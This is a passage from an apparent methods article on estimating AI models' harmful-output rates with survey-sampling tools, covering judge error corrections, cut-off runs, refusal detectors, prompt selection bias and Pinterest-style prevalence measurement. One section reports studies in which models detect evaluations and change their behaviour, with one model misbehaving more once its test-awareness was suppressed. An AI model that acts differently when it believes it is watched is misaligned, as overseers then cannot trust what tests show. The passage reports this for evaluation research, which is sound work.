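| The follow-ups are a random sample of the cut-off runs | Second step | Resuming the shortest runs first |
| Every follow-up finishes, with the same chance of harm as the run it completes | Second step | Starting again from the beginning |
| People label a random sample of each group | First step | Labelling only flagged runs |
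| The judge's labels do not depend on which runs people label | First step | Tuning the judge on the same human labels |
| The human labels are correct | First step | Missing a harmful action deep in a long transcript |

The random samples can use unequal probabilities if the evaluator knows them and weights each sampled item by the inverse of its probability. Each group also needs at least one human label.

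The proof does not require an accurate judge, equal accuracy in the two groups, or data missing at random. It also allows for a judge that sometimes returns no verdict. The evaluator can record these missing verdicts as 0, as long as those runs can also be selected for human labeling, because the human correction removes the resulting error.

Removing both biases makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 runs, 150 follow-ups, and human labels for 200 completed and 100 followed-up runs, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the uncorrected rate. In this example the uncorrected rate would usually be closer to the true rate, but the evaluator could not know that without making the corrections.

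The judge's labels do not help much in this form because 63% of its flags on completed runs are false alarms. Human labels alone, weighted by group, would have a standard error of 1.1 points. The evaluator can instead multiply the judge's labels by a separate factor λ in each group, as in regression estimation. The best values are about 0.36 for completed runs and 0.74 for followed-up runs, where harm is more common and flags are more often right, and they reduce the standard error to 1.0 point. The estimate stays exactly unbiased if the evaluator fixes both factors in advance.

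An evaluator may want to see some human labels before choosing which other outputs to label, in case the judge makes many mistakes on followed-up runs. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) proves that this is valid in large samples if the evaluator sets every output's labelling probability in each wave and weights the labels accordingly. If an output had a 10% chance of a human label in the first wave and, if it was still unlabelled, a 50% chance in the second, a label from the second wave gets a weight of 1/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 2.2. The evaluator then averages the results of the waves, using shares fixed in advance.

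Kluger and Bates's proof assumes error-free human labels and labelling probabilities that stay away from both 0 and 1. An evaluator who labels every flagged output in the first wave breaks the second assumption, because the second-wave weights for those outputs would divide by zero. The proof also assumes that the cheap measurement exists for every unit. For cut-off runs it exists only after the follow-up, so the evaluator has to apply the method within each group and combine the estimates, weighted by each group's share.

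### When people label only completed runs

Human labelling often starts before any follow-up, so an evaluator may have human labels for completed runs only. Applying the judge's average error on those runs to all runs can bias the estimate. In the example, the judge's rate over both groups is 6.6%, and adding the completed runs' correction of −2.64 points gives 4.0%, which is too low.

Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the true average gaps between true and judged labels in completed and cut-off runs, and let W₂ be the share of runs that the limit cuts off. The bias of the pooled correction is

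W₂(δ₁ − δ₂) = 0.3 × (−2.64 + 1.20) = −0.43 points.

The judge is equally accurate in both groups, but the average gap also depends on how common harm is. With a harmful-output rate of θ, it is θ(1 − Se) − (1 − θ)(1 − Sp), and completed runs offer more chances for false alarms and fewer for misses. Substituting this into the bias gives

W₂(θ₁ − θ₂)(2 − Se − Sp),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two groups' harmful-output rates. This is the original bias from the missing runs, −2.4 points, multiplied by the judge's two error rates added together, or 18%.

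Lee and colleagues list what must be the same in the human-labelled outputs and the outputs under test for each estimator to work. The table applies their list to the example. In every row but the last, the human labels come from completed runs. The final column shows the case where the judge's specificity falls to 90% on followed-up runs.

| Estimator | What must be the same in both groups | Same judge accuracy | Lower specificity in follow-ups |
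|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Harmful-output rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Regression or post-stratification | Harmful share of flagged runs and of unflagged runs | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Difference | Average gap between true and judged labels | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Joint, with human labels from both groups | Nothing | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The regression estimator was the most precise of these estimators when people labelled a random sample of all outputs. Here it is worse than the difference estimator, because it gets its precision by giving more weight to the harmful share of the human-labelled outputs, which are not representative of all outputs.

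Fiedler calls the Rogan–Gladen calibration "judge-centric" because it describes the judge and not the outputs. But longer runs give a judge more material to misread, so its specificity could easily fall. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, specificity fell by 12 points when agents had memory. In the example, a 7-point drop is enough to turn an exact estimate into one that is 50% too high.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they check diagnoses in electronic records by reviewing some patients more closely. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) simulates 5,000 patients, of whom 14% have the outcome and 30% have it in their records. In simulations where the 850 reviewed patients were not a random sample, 37% of them had the outcome and 40% had it recorded. The simulations were designed to study treatment effects,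 but their figures can also be used to compare corrections for a simple rate. The pooled difference correction would give 30% + (37% − 40%) = 27%, almost twice the true rate. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 14%, because the simulated records had the same error rates for everyone.

Even a few human labels from followed-up runs make the joint estimator unbiased, though imprecise. An evaluator with a fixed number of human labels should therefore save some until the follow-up is complete.

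### Errors in detecting refusals

Many evaluations sort outputs into refusals, harmless answers and harmful answers, and any of the three can end up in the wrong category. A refusal filter may set aside a harmful answer that begins with an apology, and a judge may flag a refusal as harmful because it describes the danger. The evaluator needs error rates for all three categories. In this hypothetical example, each column shows how the filter and judge together record one kind of output.

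| Recorded as | True refusals | True harmless answers | True harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 4% | 10% |
| Harmless answer | 9% | 90% | 20% |
| Harmful answer | 1% | 6% | 70% |

Let a, b and c be the true shares of refusals, harmless answers and harmful answers. The recorded shares are then

refusals: 0.90a + 0.04b + 0.10c
harmless answers: 0.09a + 0.90b + 0.20c
harmful answers: 0.01a + 0.06b + 0.70c.

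The evaluator solves the three equations for a, b and c using the recorded shares. In matrix form, this means multiplying the recorded shares by the inverse of the table. Lee and colleagues write the Rogan–Gladen correction this way for two categories and discuss an extension to more.

Using three categories matters when models refuse at different rates. For example, an update might make a model refuse far less but leave its harmful-output rate at 4%.

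| | Refusals | Harmless answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, true | 60% | 36% | 4.0% |
| Old version, recorded | 55.8% | 38.6% | 5.6% |
| New version, true | 10% | 86% | 4.0% |
| New version, recorded | 12.8% | 79.1% | 8.1% |

If the evaluator combines refusals and harmless answers into one "not harmful" category, the pipeline's specificity on the old version is 97.1%. Applying that figure to the new version gives a harmful-output rate of 7.7%, nearly twice the true rate. The estimate is too high because the new version gives many more harmless answers, which the judge wrongly flags six times as often as refusals. Solving the three equations gives 4.0% for both versions.

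The equations have a single solution unless one column of the table is a mixture of the other two. For example, if the pipeline recorded 47% of harmful answers as refusals, 49.5% as harmless and 3.5% as harmful, the column for harmful answers would be the exact midpoint of the other two. Ten harmful answers would then produce the same recorded counts, on average, as five refusals and five harmless answers, and collecting more data would not help distinguish them. This cannot happen if the pipeline records more than half of each category correctly. But if one column is close to a mixture of the others, small errors can change the solution a lot, and some of the estimated shares may be negative.

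The three-way correction also requires the judge to have the same error rates on the human-labelled outputs as on the outputs under test. An evaluator with human labels for a random sample of the outputs under test can avoid both requirements by applying the joint estimator to each category. The three estimates always add up to 100%. To estimate the rate of harm among answered prompts, the evaluator divides the harmful share by the sum of the two answer shares. This ratio is only approximately unbiased.

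### What an audit of a refusal detector must sample

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, respond differently when users state their race or nationality than when they only write in a dialect. The models had to complete sentence fragments from Wikipedia. A filter searched about 26,400 responses for phrases such as "I cannot" and "provide the full prompt", and flagged 1,743 as refusals, all from Gemma.

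Two reviewers then checked 504 responses. Refusals were too rare for a simple random sample to contain many, so Haq and Saldías drew 42 responses from each combination of model, topic and filter verdict. This gave 168 flagged and 336 unflagged responses. Both reviewers agreed with the filter on all the flagged responses. Among the unflagged ones, one reviewer found three refusals and the other found two. Haq and Saldías report an average sensitivity of 98.5% for the filter.

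That figure describes the audit sample, in which a third of the responses were flagged. In the full data, the filter flagged only about 7%. The 336 unflagged responses in the sample represent about 24,700 in the full data, so each missed refusal in the sample represents roughly 73. Two or three misses in the sample would mean about 150 to 220 missed refusals in total, and a sensitivity of roughly 89% to 92%. Even this range is uncertain because there are so few misses. For three misses, a 95% interval runs from about 73% to 97%, treating the unflagged responses as one random sample.

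An audit therefore needs to include many outputs that the detector did not flag, and the auditor has to weight each result by the size of its group. Measuring a miss rate of 0.7% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points would take about 1,800 unflagged outputs.

The sample should also cover the groups that the evaluator wants to compare. Haq and Saldías compared user profiles but did not use profile to define their audit groups. Gemma refused 28.9% of prompts from users who said they were Black and 20.7% from users who said they were White. Missed refusals would barely change that gap if they were spread evenly. But the filter flagged only 0.8% of responses to instructions in Singlish, a Singaporean form of English, as refusals. If all the misses in the audit came from Gemma and were spread evenly across profiles, that rate would rise to about 2.3%.

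Errors among flagged outputs also affect the harmful-output rate, because a pipeline that counts every flagged output as harmless will miss any harmful answers among them. Finding no errors in 168 flagged responses still allows for an error rate of up to about 1.8%. If the filter flags 600 of 1,000 outputs, as many as 11 of them could be wrongly flagged answers, which would add 1.1 percentage points to the harmful-output rate if all were harmful.

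Reviewers also need a definition of refusal that fits the estimand. Haq and Saldías counted any response that failed to complete the sentence as a refusal. Of the 1,743 refusals, 38 were explicit policy blocks and the other 98% were evasions, such as asking for the rest of the prompt. Both kinds count as harmless when estimating harm per attempt. An evaluator estimating what a model would have written had it answered should separate them, because a clearer prompt may turn an evasion into an answer.

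### Bounds for runs that nobody can recover

An evaluator who has not saved the state of the cut-off runs cannot use the joint estimator, but can still combine worst-case bounds for the missing runs with a range for the judge's accuracy. Stoye (2020) developed this approach in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* for data from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had been tested and nobody knew exactly how accurate the tests were.

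Suppose the evaluator is confident only that the judge's sensitivity is between 80% and 90% and its specificity between 96% and 98%. The judge flags 4.64% of completed runs. For these runs, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the lowest harmful rate with the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity, 0.0064/0.86 = 0.7%, and the highest rate with the opposite combination, 0.0264/0.78 = 3.4%. The other 30% of runs were cut off, and anywhere from none to all of them could be harmful, so the overall rate is between 0.7 × 0.7% = 0.5% and 0.7 × 3.4% + 30% = 32.4%.

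Nearly all of that width comes from the missing runs. To reduce it, Stoye limits how selective testing could have been, measured by the odds of being tested for infected people divided by the odds for uninfected people. This ratio also equals the odds of infection among tested people divided by the odds among untested people. Stoye assumes it is at least 1, since people with symptoms were more likely to get a test. The corresponding ratio for cut-off runs is probably below 1, because harmful runs are less likely to finish. In the example it is 0.18.

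An evaluator might assume that the odds of harm are between 1 and 10 times as high in cut-off runs as in completed ones.

| Judge's accuracy | No assumption about cut-off runs | Odds of harm 1 to 10 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 1.4% to 31.4% | 2.0% to 6.5% |
| Sensitivity 80–90%, specificity 96–98% | 0.5% to 32.4% | 0.7% to 10.2% |

Uncertainty about the judge widens the range by only about 2 points when the missing runs could have any outcome. If the evaluator limits what those outcomes could be, the same uncertainty doubles the width of the range, because any error in the completed runs' rate also changes the rate that the odds imply for the missing runs. None of these ranges include sampling error.

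The limit on the odds is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on how strict it is. *How many people are infected?* (Ziegler, 2020) applied similar bounds to voluntary mass testing in Austria. Assuming only the direction of selection did little to narrow the range, but somewhat stronger assumptions narrowed it considerably.

Stoye also explains why the assumed range should be for sensitivity and specificity. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari instead assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. This means that at least 10% of people who tested negative were infected, so the lower bound on the infection rate stays above zero even if every test is negative. The upper bound also can't fall below 40%, whatever the test results are. If 10% of tests were positive, the assumption would imply a sensitivity between 22% and 53%, far below what Stoye considers plausible.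 Similarly, an evaluator who assumes that 1% to 5% of unflagged outputs are harmful rules out a harmful-output rate below 1% before running the test.

The range for the judge's accuracy can come from human labels even if those labels contain errors. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives bounds on a test's sensitivity and specificity when the reference test is imperfect, and recommends them as inputs to Stoye's bounds.

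If the evaluator can resume some of the missing runs, the bounds only need to cover the rest. Suppose one in five of the randomly chosen follow-ups cannot finish. The unrecoverable share then falls from 30% of all runs to 6%, and those runs add 6 points to the range.

### Borrowing corrections from earlier studies

Political scientists have long faced both errors in surveys of voter turnout. Voters are more likely to answer the survey, and some non-voters say that they voted. In *Correcting Surveys for Non-Response and Measurement Error Using Auxiliary Information*, Jackman (1999) proposed correcting both errors with validation studies, which compare answers to earlier surveys with official voting records to measure the size of each error. Averaging across the studies gives bounds on true turnout and a corrected estimate for a new survey that has not been validated.

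Selb and Munzert, in *Voter overrepresentation, vote misreporting, and turnout bias in postelection surveys*, build on Jackman's work and give the arithmetic. Let t be true turnout among respondents, M₁ the share of non-voters who say they voted, and M₂ the share of voters who say they didn't. Let s be the response rate, and let O be turnout among respondents divided by turnout among non-respondents. Then

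reported turnout = t(1 − M₂) + (1 − t)M₁
true turnout = t × [s + (1 − s)/O].

Solving the first equation for t is the Rogan–Gladen correction. The second then adjusts for non-response.

In Selb and Munzert's hypothetical example, true turnout is 70%, half the sample responds, and turnout is 80% among respondents and 60% among the rest. If 27% of non-voters and 1% of voters misreport, close to the averages they found, reported turnout is 84.6%. Correcting only the misreporting gives 80%, correcting only the non-response gives 74%, and correcting both gives 70%. Unlike in the cut-off runs, both errors bias the estimate in the same direction, so each correction helps on its own.

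Error rates are hard to borrow because they vary greatly between surveys. Selb and Munzert reviewed 49 validation studies from six countries. The share of non-voters who claimed to have voted ranged from about 10% in a Swedish survey in 1970 to 68% in a Norwegian one in 1985. In the example, borrowing the Swedish figure would give a turnout of 73%, and the Norwegian one 47%. Part of the variation was predictable. For example, non-voters were more likely to misreport in elections with high turnout, perhaps because they were more embarrassed. A model using such features predicted the total error in 42 other surveys and was typically off by 4.8 points.

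An AI evaluator could use Jackman's approach by taking the judge's error rates, and the ratio of harm in completed and cut-off runs, from earlier evaluations that had follow-ups and human labels. The variation in turnout surveys suggests using many earlier evaluations and reporting the range of results. It is better to measure both errors in the survey itself. *Bias in Self-Reported Voting and How It Distorts Turnout Models* describes a case where researchers can do this, because Danish administrative records show who voted among both respondents and non-respondents to the national election survey.

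*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (Sen and Lahiri, 2024) borrows a different kind of correction. It uses data from six US surveys of about 5,000 people each. Three recruited people from a random sample of addresses, and three were opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Some opt-in respondents appear to answer "yes" to everything. Between 6% and 11% of young and Hispanic adults in those panels said they had received at least three of four government benefits, when the true figure was about 0.1%.

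Weighting could not fix false answers. On 12 questions with known benchmarks, one opt-in panel had an average error of 8.7 points with standard weights and 9.1 points with propensity weights, compared with 2.5 points for the corresponding address-based survey. Sen and Lahiri then measured how far two of the opt-in panels differed from two of the address-based surveys for each question and age group, and subtracted those differences from the third opt-in panel's results. The third panel's largest error fell from 22 points to 9.

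The subtracted differences include both the error from false answers and any selection bias left after weighting. This is not a problem if the new panel has the same total bias as the old ones, which was plausible here because all three panels used the same quotas and ran in the same month.

The same assumption is riskier for AI models, because the average gap between true and judged labels changes with the harmful-output rate even when the judge stays the same. In the cut-off runs, the right correction is −1.2 points at a harmful-output rate of 10% and −2.64 points at 2%. An evaluator who learned the −1.2-point correction from a more harmful model and applied it to the completed runs' 4.64% would report 3.4% instead of 2.0%.

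## Prompts and outputs as a sampled population

Every proof of unbiasedness so far assumes that the evaluator drew the prompts at random from a list, with known probabilities. Pollsters can draw from a register of addresses, but most AI evaluators have no such list of prompts, so they write their own, generate them with a language model or copy them from older tests.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their items, and 7.0% used random sampling alone. Another 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to get. Many benchmarks combined several sources, with 43.3% including new handwritten items, 42.6% reusing data from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% using items from a language model. Most of these benchmarks test abilities rather than safety, but harmful requests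 are probably no easier to list than the tasks used to test abilities.

### Prompts without a frame

A handwritten prompt has no known inclusion probability, because nobody can say how likely its author was to think of it. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides by that probability, so it cannot be applied. Prompts that the author would never have thought of had an inclusion probability of zero, and weighting cannot make up for their absence.

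Choosing prompts deliberately lets an author test a model on questions that a random sample of ordinary requests might not contain, such as ones about nerve agents. The results can then show that the model gives harmful answers to such questions, but not how often users receive them.

An evaluator who generates prompts with a language model has a random sample only of what that model writes under the evaluator's instructions. The sample may not represent the requests people send.

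### Meng's error formula

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average, however the sample came about:

error = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ.

Here f is the share of the population in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the values in the population. The selection correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a unit's value and whether it is in the sample. The formula assumes only that the recorded values are correct.

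Suppose there are a million possible prompts, 5% of which produce a harmful output, and a benchmark contains 520 of them. Then f is 0.00052, √((1 − f)/f) is 43.8 and σ is 0.218. With a selection correlation of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 43.8 × 0.218, or about 4.8 percentage points. The benchmark would show a harmful-output rate of 9.8%, almost twice the true rate. A random sample of only 21 prompts would typically be as accurate.

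Here, a correlation of 0.005 means that prompts that produce harm were about twice as likely to enter the benchmark as other prompts, which is a mild preference for someone writing a safety test. Meng found a correlation of the same size, −0.005, for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 US election. With a correlation that size, an estimate from 2.3 million people's answers is no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

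The error can also go the other way. With a correlation of −0.005, the same benchmark would show a rate of 0.2%. This could happen if the developer had already trained the model to refuse most of the benchmark's prompts.

Adding prompts doesn't remove the bias if the authors keep the same twofold preference, just as it doesn't remove bias from judge errors or missing outputs. With 5,200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from 9.0% to 10.6%, which excludes the true rate of 5%.

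The evaluator can't estimate ρ from the benchmark, because it contains only selected prompts. Meng could calculate ρ for the election survey only after officials had counted the votes. For an AI evaluator, the closest equivalent to that count is a measurement from real use.

### Prompts that are not harmful

A frame can also contain units that don't belong in it, such as closed firms in a business register. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. Without any jailbreak, the models tested answered 31% to 52% of the prompts, and 80% to 94% in some categories. But many of the requests were innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one and clearly allowed answering two, and the other seven were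 borderline.

A model that refused only the clear violation would have an "attack success rate" of 90% in that category. The original study concluded that two OpenAI models were especially vulnerable in that category, based on a rate above 80%.

Real traffic is full of innocent prompts, so including them in the sample isn't a problem in itself. They cause bias when the judge checks whether the model complied and the evaluator reports compliance as harm. An evaluator who uses such a judge should first have people check that complying with each prompt would meet the definition of harm.

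### Many outputs from few prompts

Evaluators often send each prompt many times. Survey statisticians call this two-stage sampling, because the evaluator samples prompts and then samples outputs for each one, as a surveyor might sample schools and then pupils. Outputs from the same prompt tend to be alike, so each additional one adds less information than an output from a new prompt.

With m outputs per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of r, the variance is larger than for the same number of independent outputs by a factor called the design effect:

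design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

For 200 prompts with 50 outputs each and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.4 = 20.6, so the 10,000 outputs carry as much information as about 485 independent ones. Generating more outputs from these 200 prompts could not raise this above 200/0.4 = 500.

The table shows other ways to divide 10,000 outputs when the harmful-output rate is 5%.

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Equivalent independent outputs | Standard error (points) |
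|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 485 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,174 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 7,143 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.22 |

Prompts can also resemble one another. The MLCommons benchmark *AILuminate* (2025) identifies a risk in enlarging a test with small variations on the same root prompts, and advises stating the sample size as the number of root prompts and templates. If a 520-prompt benchmark consists of families of 25 similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4 and the benchmark gives about as much precision as 153 independent prompts.

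These standard errors apply to the wider population of prompts, which Keller and colleagues call generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, which covers only the 200 prompts in the test, the standard error is 0.17 points instead of 0.99. NIST notes that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the questions' scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example, they would be about six times as wide as they should be.

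Keller and colleagues also analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, in which each question has its own difficulty. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. They also separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% on both a set of problems about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies, but they answered each table question more consistently. An evaluator could use the same analysis to decide whether to add more prompts or generate more outputs per prompt.

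None of this removes selection bias, because the interval for generalized accuracy treats the questions as a random draw from similar ones.

### At least one success in K draws

Some evaluators send a prompt K times and count it as a success if any of the outputs is harmful. This is a different estimand from the harmful-output rate. If each output has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful output is

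1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each output has a p = 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful output in K = 392 independent draws is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a well-known study had drawn that many outputs per prompt for its own jailbreak, which succeeded on 89% of prompts. The rival jailbreak succeeded on 31%, but the study had drawn only one output per prompt for it, so we can't tell from these two rates which jailbreak works better.

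Two models with the same harmful-output rate can also differ greatly on the at-least-one measure. Suppose two models each have a harmful-output rate of 1%. The first has a 1% chance of a harmful output on every prompt, while the second always gives harmful outputs on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. With 49 draws per prompt, the first model produces at least one harmful output on 39% of prompts and the second on 1%. In experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, the rate per output stayed near 20% across most randomness settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 draws varied widely.

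The at-least-one measure suits a threat from someone who will keep trying, provided that K matches the number of tries they would make. An evaluator who saves the result for every output can report both quantities. If s of a prompt's m outputs are harmful, an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one harmful output in K draws, for any K up to m, is

1 − C(m − s, K)/C(m, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One harmful output in 50, for example, gives a 20% chance of at least one in ten draws.

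Published figures don't always allow this conversion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a result from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate per response could be anywhere from 4/1,640 (0.2%) to 20/1,640 (1.2%).

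### Prompts that depend on earlier outputs

Human testers usually follow up on whatever looks promising. This is a good way to find failures, but it makes a prompt's chance of selection depend on earlier results. Suppose 10 of 100 equally common topics always lead to harmful outputs and the other 90 never do. A tester tries one prompt per topic, then sends four more on each topic that produced a harmful output. The tester ends up with 140 outputs, 50 of them harmful, which gives a rate of 36% when the true rate is 10%.

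In this case the tester can recover the 10% by averaging within each topic first, because the follow-up rule is fixed. More generally, Kluger and Bates's result for human labels suggests that later choices of prompts can also depend on earlier results if the evaluator sets and records every selection probability, which a tester who follows hunches can't do.

Kaur recommends counting such a campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial would start again with a different tester or random seed and no information from the first. Counting each prompt as a trial would greatly overstate how much evidence the campaign provides.

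### Changing model versions

A harmful-output rate describes one version of a model. If the provider updates the model halfway through a test and the rate rises from 2% to 6%, the combined estimate of 4% describes neither version. If the evaluator tests one category of harm before the update and another after it, they may also mistake the change for a difference between the categories.

Sending the prompts in random order prevents that confusion. Repeating a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the test can reveal a large change but not a small one. It is better to use a fixed model version where the provider offers one and to record the version with every output.

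### Models that detect tests

Survey theory assumes that measuring a unit doesn't change its value, just as a household's rent doesn't change when an interviewer calls. But a language model may behave differently when it detects a test, which would bias the results even if the evaluator drew the prompts at random from real requests. Weighting can't remove this bias because every output in the sample came from a test.

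Many models can detect tests, but the effect on their behaviour varies. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could tell tests from other interactions better than chance. Framing requests as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. Of 140 comparisons of different framings on HarmBench prompts, 21 showed a significant effect, whereas chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% level. Compliance rose by as much as 30 points in some comparisons.

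Nayan and colleagues warn that test results make models look safer than they are. But a test that looks hypothetical could overstate harm, because the models refused less often under that framing. The evaluator therefore can't assume the direction of the bias.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appears to largely distinguish tests from real use, though the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives more reason for concern. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered that model's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested, it became more likely to misbehave in some test scenarios.

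Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often a model detects a test because, as the specification-gaming study's researchers note, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The remarks were very rare in that study's own tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests showed internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

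Some testers have decided not to report full results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, which had often recognised the scenarios. That set consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, so it was also severely clustered.

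### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, measures how much of what its users see breaks its rules, and its system meets the sampling conditions that AI benchmarks lack. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run daily for more than a year. The frame is every item that users viewed that day, and the estimand is the share of views that went to violating items:

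θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ,

where Cⱼ is the number of views of item j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item violates the policy.

Violations are rare, so the system is more likely to sample items that have many views or a high risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to Cⱼ(sⱼ + ε), where Cⱼ is its view count, sⱼ is its risk score, and ε is a small constant that keeps every chance above zero. Items without a score get a typical one, so new content stays in the sampling frame.

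A language model labels the sampled items. For draws with replacement, the system applies the 1943 Hansen–Hurwitz weights to both the violating views and all views, and divides one total by the other:

θ̂ = Σ(CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of drawing item i, and both sums run over the draws. With these probabilities the view counts cancel, so each draw gets a weight of 1/(sᵢ + ε).

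For example, suppose a sample of 1,000 draws contains 400 items with a score of 0.5, of which 60 violate the policy, and 600 items with a score of 0.01, of which three do. Ignoring ε, the weights are 2 and 100. The estimate is

(60 × 2 + 3 × 100)/(400 × 2 + 600 × 100) = 420/60,800 = 0.7%,

although 6.3% of the sampled items are violations. The risk score affects which items the system labels, but it does not count as a label. A poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, a severe decline in the score's quality widened the confidence interval by 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

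In production, using the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. But relying too heavily on the score widens the interval. In the simulations, raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-score items then received very large weights.

Pinterest normally reports the rate without correcting for label errors. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelling model's false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and people's labels approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. At the first threshold, about one in ten reported violations is a false alarm. That may be acceptable for tracking a trend, but an evaluator who publishes the rate itself should correct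 it sooner.

Pinterest measures the labelling model's error rates by sending a random part of the daily sample to human reviewers. Random selection matters because the model may make more errors on risky or popular items, and a validation set chosen for convenience would contain the wrong mix of items. Because the reviewed items are a random part of the sample, Pinterest could also use their human labels in a difference estimator, which doesn't require the model to be equally accurate on all items.

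Dobi and colleagues attribute day-to-day changes in many policy areas more to labelling decisions and shifts in the topics people view than to sampling error. Labelling more items would not reduce the changes from those two sources.

### Logged AI conversations

An AI company that stores its users' conversations could measure harm in much the same way. The log is the sampling frame, and the company can draw conversations from it with known probabilities, setting higher probabilities for those with higher risk scores.

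| Condition | Pinterest | Logged AI conversations | Handwritten benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the units | Every item viewed that day | Stored conversations only | None |
| Known selection probabilities | Yes | Yes, if the company samples at random | No |
| Measurement leaves the value unchanged | Yes | Yes, the reply already exists | No, if the model detects the test |

Refusals appear in the log as replies, and the company can also record timeouts and blocked replies. As in classical survey theory, the share of yesterday's replies that were harmful is a fixed number, so a company that labelled every reply correctly would have no sampling error.

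Some users opt out of having their conversations stored, and some business contracts forbid it. If those users make different requests, the log is missing part of the population, and weighting can't replace it. A single harmful exchange may stretch over many messages, so the company has to choose between a rate per reply and a rate per conversation. Past traffic is also weak evidence about future attackers, or about a model that nobody has used yet.

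OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* addresses the last of these problems by taking recent conversations, removing the older model's reply and having the new model write a new one. The share of new replies that show misbehaviour forecasts the rate after release, which OpenAI can then compare with the rate in real traffic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, the company tested the method on four GPT-5 series models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

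*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method did well on kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold between model versions. The simulation was closer to the new rate than the previous version's rate was in 8 of 11 cases, and was more accurate than a set of deliberately challenging prompts in all 4 cases where both were compared. For GPT-5.4, the paper reports that the simulation predicted the direction of such changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. The models showed signs of detecting a test about as often in the simulation as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

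These comparisons check the choice of prompts better than they check the labels. If the same judge labels the simulated and the real replies, it will probably make similar mistakes on both, so the forecast can match the later measurement even if both are wrong. Users wrote their earlier messages in reply to the older model, so long conversations may differ from those the new model would have had.

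Outside evaluators rarely have access to private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, OpenAI, 2026) examines whether public collections of conversations could substitute for these logs. These collections contain real requests, but if users chose to share their conversations, the selection correlation is again unknown.

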